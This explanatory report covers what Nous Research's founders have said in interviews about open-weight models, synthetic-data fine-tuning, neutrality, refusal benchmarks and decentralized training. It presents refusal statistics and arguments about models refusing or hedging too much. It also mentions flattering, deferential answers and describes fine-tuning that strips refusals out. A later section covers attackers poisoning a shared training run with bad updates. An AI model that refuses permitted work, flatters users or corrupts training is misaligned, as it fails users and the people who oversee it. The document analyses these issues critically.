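# What Nous Research's founders have said in interviews about open-source AI

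## The founders and the record of their interviews

Nous Research is an American company that develops open-source artificial intelligence. It grew out of a group of volunteers who met online and modified language models that larger companies had released. In February 2024 it had only just become a corporation. Its best-known products are Hermes, a family of language models, and Hermes Agent, a 2026 program that lets a language model carry out tasks for its user. On its website, the company gives its mission as "to create and proliferate open access to intelligence".

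Two of the co-founders, Karan Malhotra and Jeffrey Quesnelle, have done most of the work of explaining Nous Research's views in public. In podcasts and press interviews since early 2024, they have argued that users rather than companies should decide how a model behaves, and that control of powerful models should be widely shared. They usually use some terms without defining them.

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, the program reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Training on a large share of the internet produces a foundation model, also called a base model. Quesnelle told the podcaster Sina Habibian, in *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the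 human mind* (2025), that the idea was to model "every word humans have ever written". A base model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning, a second and far cheaper round of training on a smaller set of examples, changes how it behaves.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so people can run it on their own machines, fine-tune it and pass on the result. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Open weights alone do not reveal the training data or the code used for training. Nous started out fine-tuning other people's open-weight models, which is why its founders talk so much about the companies that make foundation models and what happens if those companies stop giving their models away.

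### How the group formed

Malhotra came to language models through fiction. In *Data synthesis for SOTA LLMs*, a 2024 episode of the machine learning podcast Practical AI, he recalled finding a shared notebook for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose weights OpenAI had released. He used it to fine-tune imitators of Edgar Allan Poe and H. P. Lovecraft. OpenAI then did not release GPT-3's weights, which left hobbyists who had been modifying GPT-2 without a comparable model to work on. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released GPT-J as a replacement. Malhotra and others learned to work with language models in the communities around models like it.

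Meta's release of LLaMA, a foundation model, changed what such hobbyists could do. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned it on answers from an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. Malhotra wondered whether answers from the stronger GPT-4 alone would work better, and found that a Twitter developer known as Teknium was already collecting them. Malhotra had some spare computing time through Open Assistant, a volunteer project, and the two pooled their examples. They first fine-tuned a model that someone else had already fine-tuned, and Malhotra called the result "okay". On their second attempt they fine-tuned LLaMA itself, which produced the first Hermes.

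They published it under the name Nous Research, from the Greek word for intellect. At the time, the name was only a label for their collaboration. Hermes did well enough on standard tests that strangers accused the pair of training it on the test questions. Malhotra recalls that they replied, "what's benchmarks?" Other people asked to join, but Malhotra told Practical AI that there was no group to join, "just two guys", so they opened a private server on the chat platform Discord.

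Quesnelle had been programming for about 20 years and had worked on autonomous driving. He wanted to write software that would generate choose-your-own-adventure stories, partly because he considers himself a terrible creative writer. He was limited by context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. His first model could handle 512 tokens. LLaMA could handle 2,048 but failed beyond that, because it uses a number for each token's position and had not been trained on positions above the limit.

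These position numbers need not be whole, so Quesnelle tried dividing them by two. Token 4,096 then gets position 2,048, which is familiar from training, and neighbouring tokens are half a step apart. To stretch the context by a factor *s*, one gives the model *p*/*s* in place of position *p*. He was surprised that this worked on a model that had already been trained. The relative distances were apparently enough for LLaMA to track word order.

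Quesnelle posted the trick on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. Bowen Peng, who had been working on a more advanced version, messaged him charts and data, and they began to collaborate. Teknium then noticed a post on Twitter and invited Quesnelle to a private Discord server of about 30 people. Quesnelle recognized the names of well-known open-source researchers and felt, he told Habibian, that he had "broken into the inner circle". His work with Peng became YaRN, a method for extending context length that they developed with Enrico Shippole and EleutherAI.

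The two accounts agree fairly well. Malhotra's server starts with perhaps ten people and grows to about 40, which is consistent with Quesnelle's 30. But Malhotra says the Nous name and the first Hermes came before the server, while Quesnelle describes a circle of researchers whose server "eventually became" that of Nous. The founding date is a bigger problem. Malhotra told Fortune's reporter that volunteers had created the organization in 2022, according to Schwartz (2025), in *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*. But Hermes needed LLaMA, Alpaca and GPT-4, which all came out in February and March 2023, and Quesnelle's trick also needed LLaMA. The friendships and earlier tinkering could date from 2022, but the group did the work that made it known in 2023.

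Malhotra's description of the server in that period is the fullest account of Nous before it became a company. Members knew each other by profile pictures. Some were 16 or 17, some held good jobs at large technology firms and wanted to "let loose", and some were older and had already sold a business. They sorted themselves into groups for data, training, agents (programs that let a model act on its own) and simulation. As membership grew, the organizers admitted newcomers to a couple of channels and opened more to those who contributed, because much of the work was unreleased. Nous had incorporated and raised a first round of investment by early 2024.

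### Who speaks for Nous

Teknium and Shivani Mitra are also co-founders, but the main interviews are with Malhotra and Quesnelle. Malhotra said in February 2024 that he had not worked on the Hermes series since the first model and that it was Teknium's "baby", so his remarks about later versions describe a colleague's work. He also said he had no hand in YaRN. Quesnelle is the better source on YaRN and on the company's methods for training a model across distant computers. Peng, now chief scientist, had the original idea for those methods, drawing on his background in signal processing. He and Quesnelle appear together in one interview, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024).

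Three people have been described as Nous Research's chief executive. Practical AI's host introduced Malhotra as "co-founder and researcher". Two months later, in April 2024, the introduction to Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* called him CEO, but it was delivered by a synthetic voice. Schwartz in 2025 and Yang (2026), in *Hermes Co-Founder on Building an AI Agent That Improves Itself*, both called him "co-founder" again. In October 2025, Leo Laporte of the podcast network TWiT introduced Quesnelle as CEO (*Intelligent Machines 841 transcript*, 2025). By October 2026, Dillon Rolnick was CEO. Rolnick appears to have succeeded Quesnelle, while Malhotra's title in 2024 may have been a mistake or a start-up's loose use of titles.

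The founders sometimes speak for themselves rather than for the company. When Practical AI's hosts asked about the legal terms under which Nous could train on other companies' outputs, Malhotra answered at length and then called these his "own individual thoughts". He added that Nous as a company had no view on the matter and that its members' views varied widely.

### The main appearances

Besides appearing on general technology shows, the founders have spoken repeatedly to people who invest in or build cryptocurrency projects. The earliest example is Shaughnessy's *Nous Research* (2024), an episode of the Delphi Podcast whose guest is listed only as "Jeff from Nous Research", evidently Quesnelle. Delphi's page dates the episode 2 April 2024, but the podcast feed has 30 March, according to Metacast's *Nous Research* (2024).

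| Date | Outlet | Speaker | Audience | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2024 | Practical AI | Malhotra | Machine-learning practitioners | Origins of Nous, Hermes, training on model-written data |
| 30 March 2024 | Shaughnessy, Delphi Podcast | Quesnelle | Crypto investors | Ranking open models, crypto and AI |
| April 2024 | Latent Space | Malhotra | AI engineers | Demonstration of WorldSim, a text simulator |
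| 27 September 2024 | Peng and colleagues, AI + a16z | Quesnelle, Peng | Technology founders and investors | Training models over the internet |
| 18 March 2025 | Habibian, Into the Bytecode | Quesnelle | Crypto developers | Origins, distributed training, mind, safety, faith |
| 25 April 2025 | Schwartz, Fortune | Malhotra | Business readers | Investment and the use of a blockchain |
| 15 October 2025 | TWiT, Intelligent Machines | Quesnelle | General technology audience | Open models under the user's control |
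| 2 August 2026 | Yang, Behind the Craft | Malhotra | People who build products with AI | Hermes Agent, open and closed models |

The record also includes appearances on Wes Roth's AI Pod, a show about AI news, in July 2025, and with Raoul Pal, an investor and prominent crypto advocate, in 2026. The Latent Space item is a recorded talk with no interviewer. The simulator in it ran on Claude 3, a closed model from Anthropic.

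All of these interviews took place after the volunteer period, when Nous already had investors, so most of what the founders say about their thinking in 2022 and 2023 is recollection and can be wrong. Quesnelle, for instance, places ChatGPT's release after LLaMA's, but ChatGPT came out about three months earlier. Malhotra's February 2024 interview is the closest to the events and the most detailed, so it is the better guide where he and Quesnelle differ about Nous's beginnings.

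### How far to trust the record

Most of the hosts were on the founders' side. Daniel Whitenack of Practical AI was using a Nous model to build prototypes for a client around the time he interviewed Malhotra, and said he was a fan. Shaughnessy's podcast belongs to Delphi, and Schwartz lists Delphi Ventures among the investors in Nous's early rounds. Anjney Midha, who interviewed Quesnelle and Peng, was a general partner at the venture capital firm a16z, though Schwartz does not name that firm as a backer. Habibian told Quesnelle "I personally side with you" on the question of spreading powerful AI widely. A company that builds financial tools on the Ethereum blockchain sponsored that episode, and Habibian warns in the notes that host and guests may hold positions in the projects they discuss.

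Schwartz was writing as a reporter, and he raised his own doubt about whether Nous could keep bad actors from corrupting a training run without losing efficiency. The podcasts contain much less skepticism. They are good evidence of what the founders believed, or wanted sympathetic listeners to believe, but rather weak evidence that a model performed well or that a plan was feasible.

Software produced several of the transcripts and got some names wrong. Practical AI's guest appears as "Karen Mohocha" of "Noose Research", and Shippole appears as "Enrico Chipotle". Those errors are unlikely to mislead readers, but the Into the Bytecode transcript gets technical terms wrong. DeMo and DisTrO, the company's two methods for distributed training, appear as "MoE" and "DRRO", and DisTrO seems to appear again later as "DINO". "MoE" is the usual abbreviation for mixture of experts, an unrelated model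 design that Quesnelle discusses in the same conversation, so a reader could easily conclude that Nous invented mixture of experts.

The same transcript also seems to swap the speakers in places. Quesnelle talks for some time about superintelligence and brings up the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them. In the transcript, Habibian then asks "What about you?" and Quesnelle answers that he is still grappling with all this, and that if everything does become paperclips "we probably won't even know it happened, so who cares, right?" It makes far more sense that Quesnelle, who had just given his view, asked the question and that Habibian, his host, answered it. The joke could be either man's, and it would be unfair to hold it against Quesnelle without listening to the recording. Near the end, a passage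 on St. Augustine appears under Habibian's name, though he had just described a mostly Buddhist practice and Quesnelle had called himself a devout Catholic.

Software wrote both texts of the October 2025 interview. The transcript carries a warning that it may not be word for word. The accompanying article, TWiT's *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, is labeled "AI-generated, human-reviewed". It quotes only a few phrases, including "research collective turned company", and paraphrases the rest, including its most quotable line, that control by a tiny elite is a bigger threat than rogue superintelligence. Quesnelle had made a similar point about the concentration of power to Habibian seven months earlier, but the article's wording, and perhaps how sharply it ranks the two threats, may not be his.

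## Neutral models and synthetic data

Nous Research's founders could build models that adopt the user's values and manner long before they could afford to train a foundation model, because other companies' models were a cheap source of training examples.

### Learning from a stronger model

Malhotra told Practical AI that synthetic data is text that one model writes and a developer uses to train another. Nous's early members worked on laptops or single gaming graphics cards. They wanted useful results from models with 7 billion weights, which is far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion and small enough to run offline on a phone or a drone.

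Their solution was distillation. Malhotra compared it to an engineer who has studied computing for ten years and AI for another five giving a beginner the few tips needed to start work. A large model trained on long documents, good and bad, can restate their substance in a few clear sentences. A small model trained on those sentences learns them, though "not perfectly".

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers gardeners' questions. The developer asks a strong model to write questions and answer each one several times. One question is why tomato leaves turn yellow from the bottom up. The first answer names overwatering and a shortage of nitrogen and explains how to tell them apart, the second breaks off halfway, and the third apologizes and suggests asking a professional. The developer discards the last two and fine-tunes an open model on the first, along with thousands of other question-and-answer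 pairs. The open model learns both facts and style from these answers, without being trained to apologize.

Alpaca's makers used fewer than 100,000 such examples. Malhotra recalled that the first Hermes used between 50,000 and 100,000, all from GPT-4. He wanted GPT-4's understanding without the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behavior. He said the result was an "uncensored" model that would discuss topics OpenAI's might reject.

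The method put Nous at risk of violating terms of service that restrict what customers may do with a model's answers. In February 2024, Malhotra said that Nous gave its models away and made no money from them, and he advised against selling any model trained on GPT-4's output. Meanwhile, he said, the group could practice and be ready when a strong open model came with terms that allowed commercial use. He doubted that the closed companies would enforce their restrictions, because they had probably trained on copyrighted material themselves and a lawsuit would force them to open their records. He cited Google's chatbot Bard, which had told users that OpenAI made it. As he recounted the episode, Google denied training on OpenAI's output and OpenAI took no legal action. His doubts about enforcement do not show that the practice is allowed.

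By August 2025, Nous was applying the recipe on an industrial scale. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes about 5 million examples containing 19 billion tokens. The team's program, DataForge, starts with a passage of web text and has a model rewrite it as another kind of document, for example turning a Wikipedia article into a rap song. A model then invents a task based on the result, and another model answers it. A grading model scores the answer for qualities such as coherence, relevance and tone. If the answer fails, the program tries again up to a limit and then discards the example. The grading model always has different weights from the answering model, because models tend to favor their own answers. For tasks with checkable answers, the team ran about a thousand automatic checkers and kept only the attempts that passed. Some of the step-by-step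 reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model and roughly the kind of teacher Malhotra had been waiting for.

Fine-tuning the largest Hermes 4 took 71,616 hours of processor time, against 2,086 on older chips for the largest Hermes 3 a year earlier. It still took much less computing than training a foundation model, but nobody could do it on a gaming card.

Critics had warned that models trained on other models' writing would lose variety with each generation and eventually collapse. In reply, Quesnelle told TWiT that the synthetic data was imperfect but acted as "a multiplier", letting the team do far more than it could have done by annotating examples by hand. His colleagues were more cautious. The smallest Hermes 4 often kept reasoning until it reached its length limit, and to fix this they had to train it on its own output. Citing the danger of collapse, they trained it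 only on the markers that end the reasoning and the answer. That distinction seems right, since a small model can learn much more from a stronger model than from itself.

### The assistant as a character

If a few thousand examples can change a model's manner, it is unclear in what sense a chatbot has its own personality. Malhotra addressed this in a spring 2024 talk, a longer version of which survives in Latent Space's *This World Does Not Exist*. He said the assistant "isn't the weights" but "something drummed up by the weights".

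His reasoning starts from the base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text so far is a series of tweets, it writes more tweets. To continue so many kinds of text well, it needs a fairly good model of the world, in which bouncy balls bounce and things that float stay on the water. Fine-tuning then trains it to act as an assistant and teaches it the markers that show where its turn ends and the user's begins. The assistant is therefore one of many characters that the model could portray.

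Malhotra was demonstrating WorldSim, a text simulator meant to show some of the others. The user types made-up commands into an imaginary computer terminal, and the model describes what happens. Malhotra had it create a universe in which humans evolved and posted the first tweet after 4.5 billion years. He also had it simulate a focus group of cloak experts judging a garment. Nobody had programmed these scenes. He told the audience not to expect its numbers to be right.

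The argument supports steerable models. If the cautious, polite assistant is a role, its opinions and refusals belong to the role. A company that trains a model to play only that role has made a choice on the user's behalf, and a user who prefers another role is not damaging or misusing the model. Hermes gives the idea some support. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) found in *Hermes 3 Technical Report* that their largest model did not necessarily behave like a "helpful assistant" when the system prompt was empty. When the team changed the label on Hermes 4's turn from "assistant" to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, the model often began to talk like a peer.

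But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a finished chatbot's tendency to play the assistant is in its weights too. Malhotra more or less conceded this about GPT-4, which he found very difficult to steer away from the assistant role. Every character also draws on the same picture of the world, so changing the character may not correct a slant in that picture. And the argument is about what a model can do, not whether the user or the maker should pick the role.

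Malhotra's choice of model for WorldSim complicates his position. WorldSim ran on Claude 3, which Anthropic had trained to follow a set of written principles, and he found it much easier to steer than GPT-4. This suggests that a model can play many roles while keeping values its maker chose.

### "Aligned to you"

When Leo Laporte of TWiT asked what "neutrally aligned" meant, Quesnelle said that it "really just means aligned to you". The Hermes 3 report, which he co-wrote, says the team removed refusals from the training data and trained the model to follow its system prompt and instructions "exactly and neutrally". It states that for Hermes, "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime", and argues that safeguards belong in the software people build around a language model because the model has very little power to act by itself.

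Much of this depends on role-play. In the gardening example, the developer could ask the tomato question under a system prompt for a botanist, then under one for a grumpy neighbor, and write an answer to suit each. After enough such examples, the model learns to answer as the character in the prompt. Quesnelle told TWiT that the same applies to politics. A user can ask for the outlook of a Berkeley liberal or of anyone else, and the model should be able to put itself "in those shoes". He spoke of a "huge amount" of role-play training, though role-play made up about 6% of the tokens in Hermes 3.

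He gave a political reason for wanting such models, which he called a free speech argument. He compared closed models to the time before the printing press, when a small class controlled most information and used it to keep power. According to TWiT's article on the interview, he also accused large companies of claiming neutrality or "balance" while building in fixed viewpoints. Software drafted that article, and the closest statement in the transcript is that Nous's models will not "kowtow to a corporate line".

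Some evidence supports the charge. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) asked several models for their opinions on statements drawn from the UN's declaration of human rights, where the researchers thought a plain answer was appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%. A company that trains a model to be balanced about human rights has taken a position, even if it didn't mean to. Fisher and colleagues also cite research finding that most current models lean liberal.

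### What the refusal test found

Teknium and colleagues built a test called RefusalBench to compare how often Hermes and its rivals refuse requests. They listed 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was a refusal. A higher score generally means fewer refusals.

| Model | RefusalBench score |
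|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning first | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, answering directly | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Hermes 4 clearly refused less than most models of its time. It also refused less than Llama 3.1, which suggests that fine-tuning reduced refusals, since the largest Hermes 4 is a fine-tuned version of that model. gpt-oss-120b scored lowest in the table even though OpenAI had published its weights, so open weights alone do not make a model compliant.

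In three of the 32 categories, however, the team reversed the scoring and gave credit for refusing. These were harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. Few people would object, but the company was still deciding when a model should refuse. A year earlier, an investor's podcast page had introduced Peng and colleagues as developers of "guardrail-free" models. By 2025 the company was scoring its models partly on whether they refused requests in these three categories.

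The reversal also makes the score harder to interpret. The score is 100 × [(1 − *w*)(1 − *r*) + *wq*], where *w* is the share of prompts in the reversed categories, *q* is the refusal rate within them and *r* is the refusal rate everywhere else. If the prompts are spread evenly, *w* is 3/32, and a score of 57.1 puts *r* between about 37% (if Hermes never refused in the reversed categories) and 47% (if it always did). So even in its more willing mode, the largest Hermes 4 still refused more than a third of the ordinary prompts.

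Fewer refusals also probably don't make a model neutral. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored almost as high as Hermes on RefusalBench. Laporte complained to Quesnelle that Musk had tilted Grok to the right, and Quesnelle agreed that "putting a negative sign in front of something else" does not free a model. If they are right about Grok, a model can have a slant and still score well.

Fisher and colleagues' results point the same way. They asked the models 150 political questions, each phrased 20 ways. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. Of the four models in the main comparison, these two were also the most willing to answer harmful questions. The labeling is a weakness because GPT-4o labeled the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed only 75% of the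 time on a small sample. The researchers also suspect that the closed models had extra filters around them, which is where the Hermes 3 paper says safeguards should go. Still, a model that answers more political questions has more chances to take sides.

If neutrality means doing what the user asks, instruction-following is the more relevant measure, and Hermes did worse on it than its rivals. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, the largest Hermes 3 scored 84.9, against 87.1 for Meta's own assistant version of the same Llama model. The smallest Hermes 3 scored 62.3, against 80.2 for Meta's version. The largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 when it reasoned before answering, against 90.0 for DeepSeek-R1. These scores suggest that "exactly" overstates how well Hermes follows instructions, though IFEval does not test whether a model can hold a persona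 or adopt a worldview, which is what Quesnelle cares about most.

### Inherited leanings

A model trained on another model's writing may also pick up its opinions. Malhotra described a harmless case in which early Hermes models sometimes told users that OpenAI had made them, because GPT-4's answers did. He thought this was fine, since Nous was open about where its data came from. But Nous hadn't meant to teach Hermes this, and a political assumption could be passed on in the same way and be much harder to notice.

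The filters would probably not catch such a leaning. An apology is easy to find and delete, but an answer that treats one side of a dispute as obvious can be coherent, relevant and pleasant in tone, and so pass the grader. A grader with different weights helps against self-preference but cannot remove a leaning that both models share. The automatic checkers mostly deal with mathematics, code and formatting. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote part of Hermes 4's reasoning, took sides on political questions more often than any other model in the main comparison by Fisher and colleagues. However, the Hermes 4 examples known to come from DeepSeek-R1 concern tasks such as programming, where politics seldom arises.

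How much of this reached Hermes is unknown. None of the benchmarks in the two technical reports measures political leaning. The "Hermes 4 Technical Report" gives an impression that the model hedged less than some rivals on political questions, but that does not show whether its answers leaned one way. Quesnelle would presumably reply that a leaning matters less in a model that drops it on request, which is a fair point for users who notice the leaning and know what to ask for.

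### Whether a default can be neutral

Most people use a chatbot without thinking about a system prompt, so the model's default behavior matters a great deal. Fisher and colleagues argue that no default can be fully neutral, because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and declining to take a position favors whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and describe eight ways to approximate it.

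One of the eight, "reflective neutrality", is very close to what Quesnelle describes. The model mirrors the user's outlook, as a therapist might repeat a patient's thought without judging it. Fisher and colleagues rate this approach well for usefulness, clarity and user control, and badly for safety and fairness. They give refusal the opposite rating on every count except clarity. On this view, Nous and the companies it criticizes have each chosen a partial form of neutrality and accepted its drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues also see value in a market of models with different leanings. That may be the best defense of Hermes, which gives people another option even if it is not neutral itself.

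Laporte asked Quesnelle whether Hermes had a default. Quesnelle answered that it would follow whatever system prompt the user gave it, which leaves open what happens when there is none. Without one, the largest Hermes 3 might not act as an assistant at all. In practice, someone other than the user often writes the system prompt. When a business builds a product on Hermes, the business writes the prompt and the person typing may never see it, so "aligned to you" means aligned to whoever runs the model.

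Fisher and colleagues say mirroring also reinforces the biases people already have. Quesnelle shares this worry, and told TWiT that he most fears people will use AI to retreat further into echo chambers and stop understanding one another. He thinks a model should help its user become "a better version of you". To do that, it would sometimes have to disagree with the user. Teknium and colleagues found that Hermes 4 became noticeably less deferential, even in its reasoning, when instructed in the system prompt to stop flattering. But the people most at risk from an echo chamber are probably the least likely to write that prompt.

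## Decentralized training, crypto and the company's plans

Every Hermes model described so far was built on a foundation model that another company had given away, which Quesnelle thought was a serious weakness. "What if we don't get Llama 4?" he asked in a September 2024 discussion of the company's research with Peng and colleagues. He said that without it, the makers of closed models would keep improving them and open-source developers would be "dead in the water".

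Quesnelle told Habibian that even before Llama 3, the worry was that the whole field depended on a "benevolent third party", usually Meta, doing something that made little economic sense for it. To be safe, open-source developers had to be able to train foundation models themselves. He thought the obstacle was a shortage of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the training, rather than data, since the text was basically the internet and anyone could get it. Nous did not have 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's data-center GPU of the time. Many enthusiasts would lend their own GPUs, but only the internet linked those GPUs.

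### Sending less data

When many GPUs train one model, each processes its own share of the text and computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change. The GPUs normally exchange gradients before every update to the weights, and each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Data centers handle this traffic by linking identical GPUs with special cables that carry 400 or 800 gigabits per second.

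For a model with 40 billion weights, for example, one update at 16 bits per number is 80 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit internet connection takes 6,400 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters, and training needs many thousands of updates. An update a thousand times smaller would take 6.4 seconds to send.

Quesnelle explained the solution to Habibian through JPEG, the image format. With unlimited bandwidth, he said, people would still be sharing uncompressed pictures. JPEG describes a picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from slow changes of shade to fine detail, and drops most of the ones that matter little. DeMo, which Nous published in 2024, treats a model's updates in a similar way:

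1. Each machine adds its new gradient *G* to its momentum *M*, a slowly fading total of its past gradients, so that *M* becomes *βM* + *G*, with *β* just below 1.
2. It cuts *M* into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies the discrete cosine transform, the same mathematics as in JPEG. This turns each block into 4,096 frequencies.
3. It sends the other machines only the *k* largest frequencies in each block.
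4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from *M*. The rest stays there and builds up until it is large enough to send.
5. Every machine combines what all of them sent, reverses the transform and adjusts its copy of the weights.

DeMo differs most from JPEG in the fourth step, because it doesn't permanently discard the detail it leaves out, as JPEG does. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that JPEG also favors low frequencies, while DeMo takes the largest components at any frequency.

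Quesnelle's theory was that a model learns some things quickly and others slowly, and that these show up as different frequencies. He admitted that nobody knows what the frequencies mean. In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) also tried replacing the cosine transform with a random one. The random one worked slightly better, but they kept the cosine transform because it takes less computation. So there may be nothing special about frequencies, and the benefit seems to come from each number sent adjusting many weights a little instead of one weight a lot.

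### How far the compression goes

One of the paper's authors was Diederik Kingma, a co-founder of OpenAI who developed Adam, the most popular rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights. The team compared DeMo with AdamW, a version of that rule, on models with about 300 million and 1 billion weights. The larger model gave these results after training on 100 billion tokens:

| Method | Megabytes sent per step | Reduction | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
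|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,416.6 | none | 43% | 51% | 68% |
| DeMo, *k* = 16 | 55.2 | 44 times | 47% | 53% | 70% |
| DeMo, *k* = 2 | 6.9 | 351 times | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| DeMo, *k* = 1 | 3.4 | about 700 times | 41% | 52% | 69% |

The last three columns are scores on standard tests of common sense and simple science. Making updates about 350 times smaller did not lower these scores, and making them 700 times smaller lowered one score slightly. Quesnelle's "thousand-to-one" is therefore a bit more than the paper shows, but it is plausible for DisTrO, the family of methods that Nous developed from DeMo. Nous later found that it could send only the sign of each frequency, plus or minus, which made updates more than three times smaller still. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 times, and the upper end is well beyond the published experiments.

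The table makes DeMo look somewhat better against AdamW than it is, because AdamW ran on recommended settings. When the team tuned AdamW thoroughly in shorter runs, the model learned more per step with AdamW than with DeMo.

A more serious limitation is that the table counts only uploads, and each machine must also download what all the others send. In the 40-billion-weight illustration, a machine uploads its 80 megabytes in 6.4 seconds, but with 100 participants it needs more than ten minutes to download about 8 gigabytes. Psyche, the network that Nous built around DisTrO, hides some of this delay by letting machines start the next step while still exchanging results from the last one. Even so, Peng and colleagues write in the DeMo paper that they designed the method mainly for a small number of data centers. Quesnelle told Habibian that each participant also has to hold the whole model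 in fast memory. A 40-billion-weight model is far too big to train on a gaming card.

### The case for a blockchain

Coordinating strangers' computers also requires tracking who is taking part, handing out the text and noticing when a machine drops out or cheats. Quesnelle wanted to do this without a central server or a middleman, and concluded that "crypto rails" already offered a way. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without any one of them owning it. In Psyche, a program on the Solana blockchain lists the participants and supplies the random numbers that decide which machine gets which text. The machines send updates directly to each other.

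Malhotra gave Schwartz two reasons for using a blockchain. It could pay people for their idle computing power, so that they contributed it "less as a donation but more as a transaction". It could also protect against bad actors, who could send back updates that poison the model. Here Malhotra pointed to Byzantine fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working correctly when some of its parts fail or send false information. He understood why AI researchers distrusted crypto, which he said had "a lot of room for grift", and said the founders had hesitated to add a blockchain until their work on distributed training. But he called a blockchain "really the only way" to make such a large and democratic training run possible.

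The payment argument is fairly good, since payment would probably bring in much more hardware than goodwill, but calling it "the only way" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares training networks with two older projects. Folding@home, whose volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, had at its peak more than twice the computing speed of the largest active training network in late 2025. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly enough for a frontier-scale AI data center.

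The protection argument is weaker because a blockchain can establish that a certain machine submitted a certain update, but not that the update came from honest training on the assigned text. Nous partly supported Schwartz's doubts about bad actors when it acknowledged in "Democratizing AI" that practical verification "is still an open problem". Its approach was to have two machines do the same work and compare the results, which uses extra computing power. Even machines that do the work honestly produce slightly different results, because they round numbers differently and their copies of the model are not quite identical. If the permitted difference is too small, the network rejects honest work, and if it is too large, an attacker can gradually steer the model.

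Another company, Covenant AI, checked participants' updates more directly. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. Participants lose points if their update helps more with random text than with the text they were supposed to train on. Covenant also used a blockchain and let anyone with the hardware join. Its success supports Malhotra's view that crypto and open participation can work together, although the defense against bad updates came mainly from the validator's tests.

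### What Psyche trained

Nous first publicly tested DisTrO in 2024 by training a model with 15 billion weights. The GPUs came from Oracle, Lambda Labs and other data center companies. The next run, Consilience, was to have 40 billion weights and train on 20 trillion tokens. Nous let only approved participants join and promised to open the network to everyone over time.

In the post *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds* on the company's forum, someone building a home computer around a top gaming card asked whether they could contribute. The reply was that Nous was taking on groups with 64 H100s for now and would accommodate smaller contributions later. Schwartz also reported that Psyche would start with people with access to data centers.

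Consilience stopped far short of its target. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6% of the plan. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing would give about 25%. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller Meta model from 2023, beat it on all seven tests in the comparison. Consilience had used more than three times as much computing as Llama 2 7B, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

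Lidin and colleagues were comparing a rival's unfinished model with their own finished one, and Nous had deliberately avoided choosing data to raise test scores. But a model that scored at the level of guessing on MMLU was not a replacement for Llama 4. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called the run a milestone and said the company was moving "from provability to performance" and would run smaller experiments to find a better recipe for future foundation models. By October 2025 the Psyche Foundation, a non-profit that publishes models from the network, was posting test models with 4 billion weights.

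Other groups have since gone further:

| Run | Company | Weights | Tokens | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with at least eight B200 data-center GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone; mostly consumer GPUs |

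Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as many tokens. Pluralis-8B came closest to what Quesnelle had described in 2024. According to *Agora* (2026), it was trained over 40 days on 330 machines that could join or leave at any time. Each machine held only one slice of the model, which avoided the memory problem that keeps gaming cards out of a network like Psyche.

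Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet, including Consilience, had used about a thousandth of the computing used for leading models such as Grok 4. The computing used in such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier models. Even if both trends continued, catching up would take five and a half years, and Epoch AI thought this was unlikely to happen this decade.

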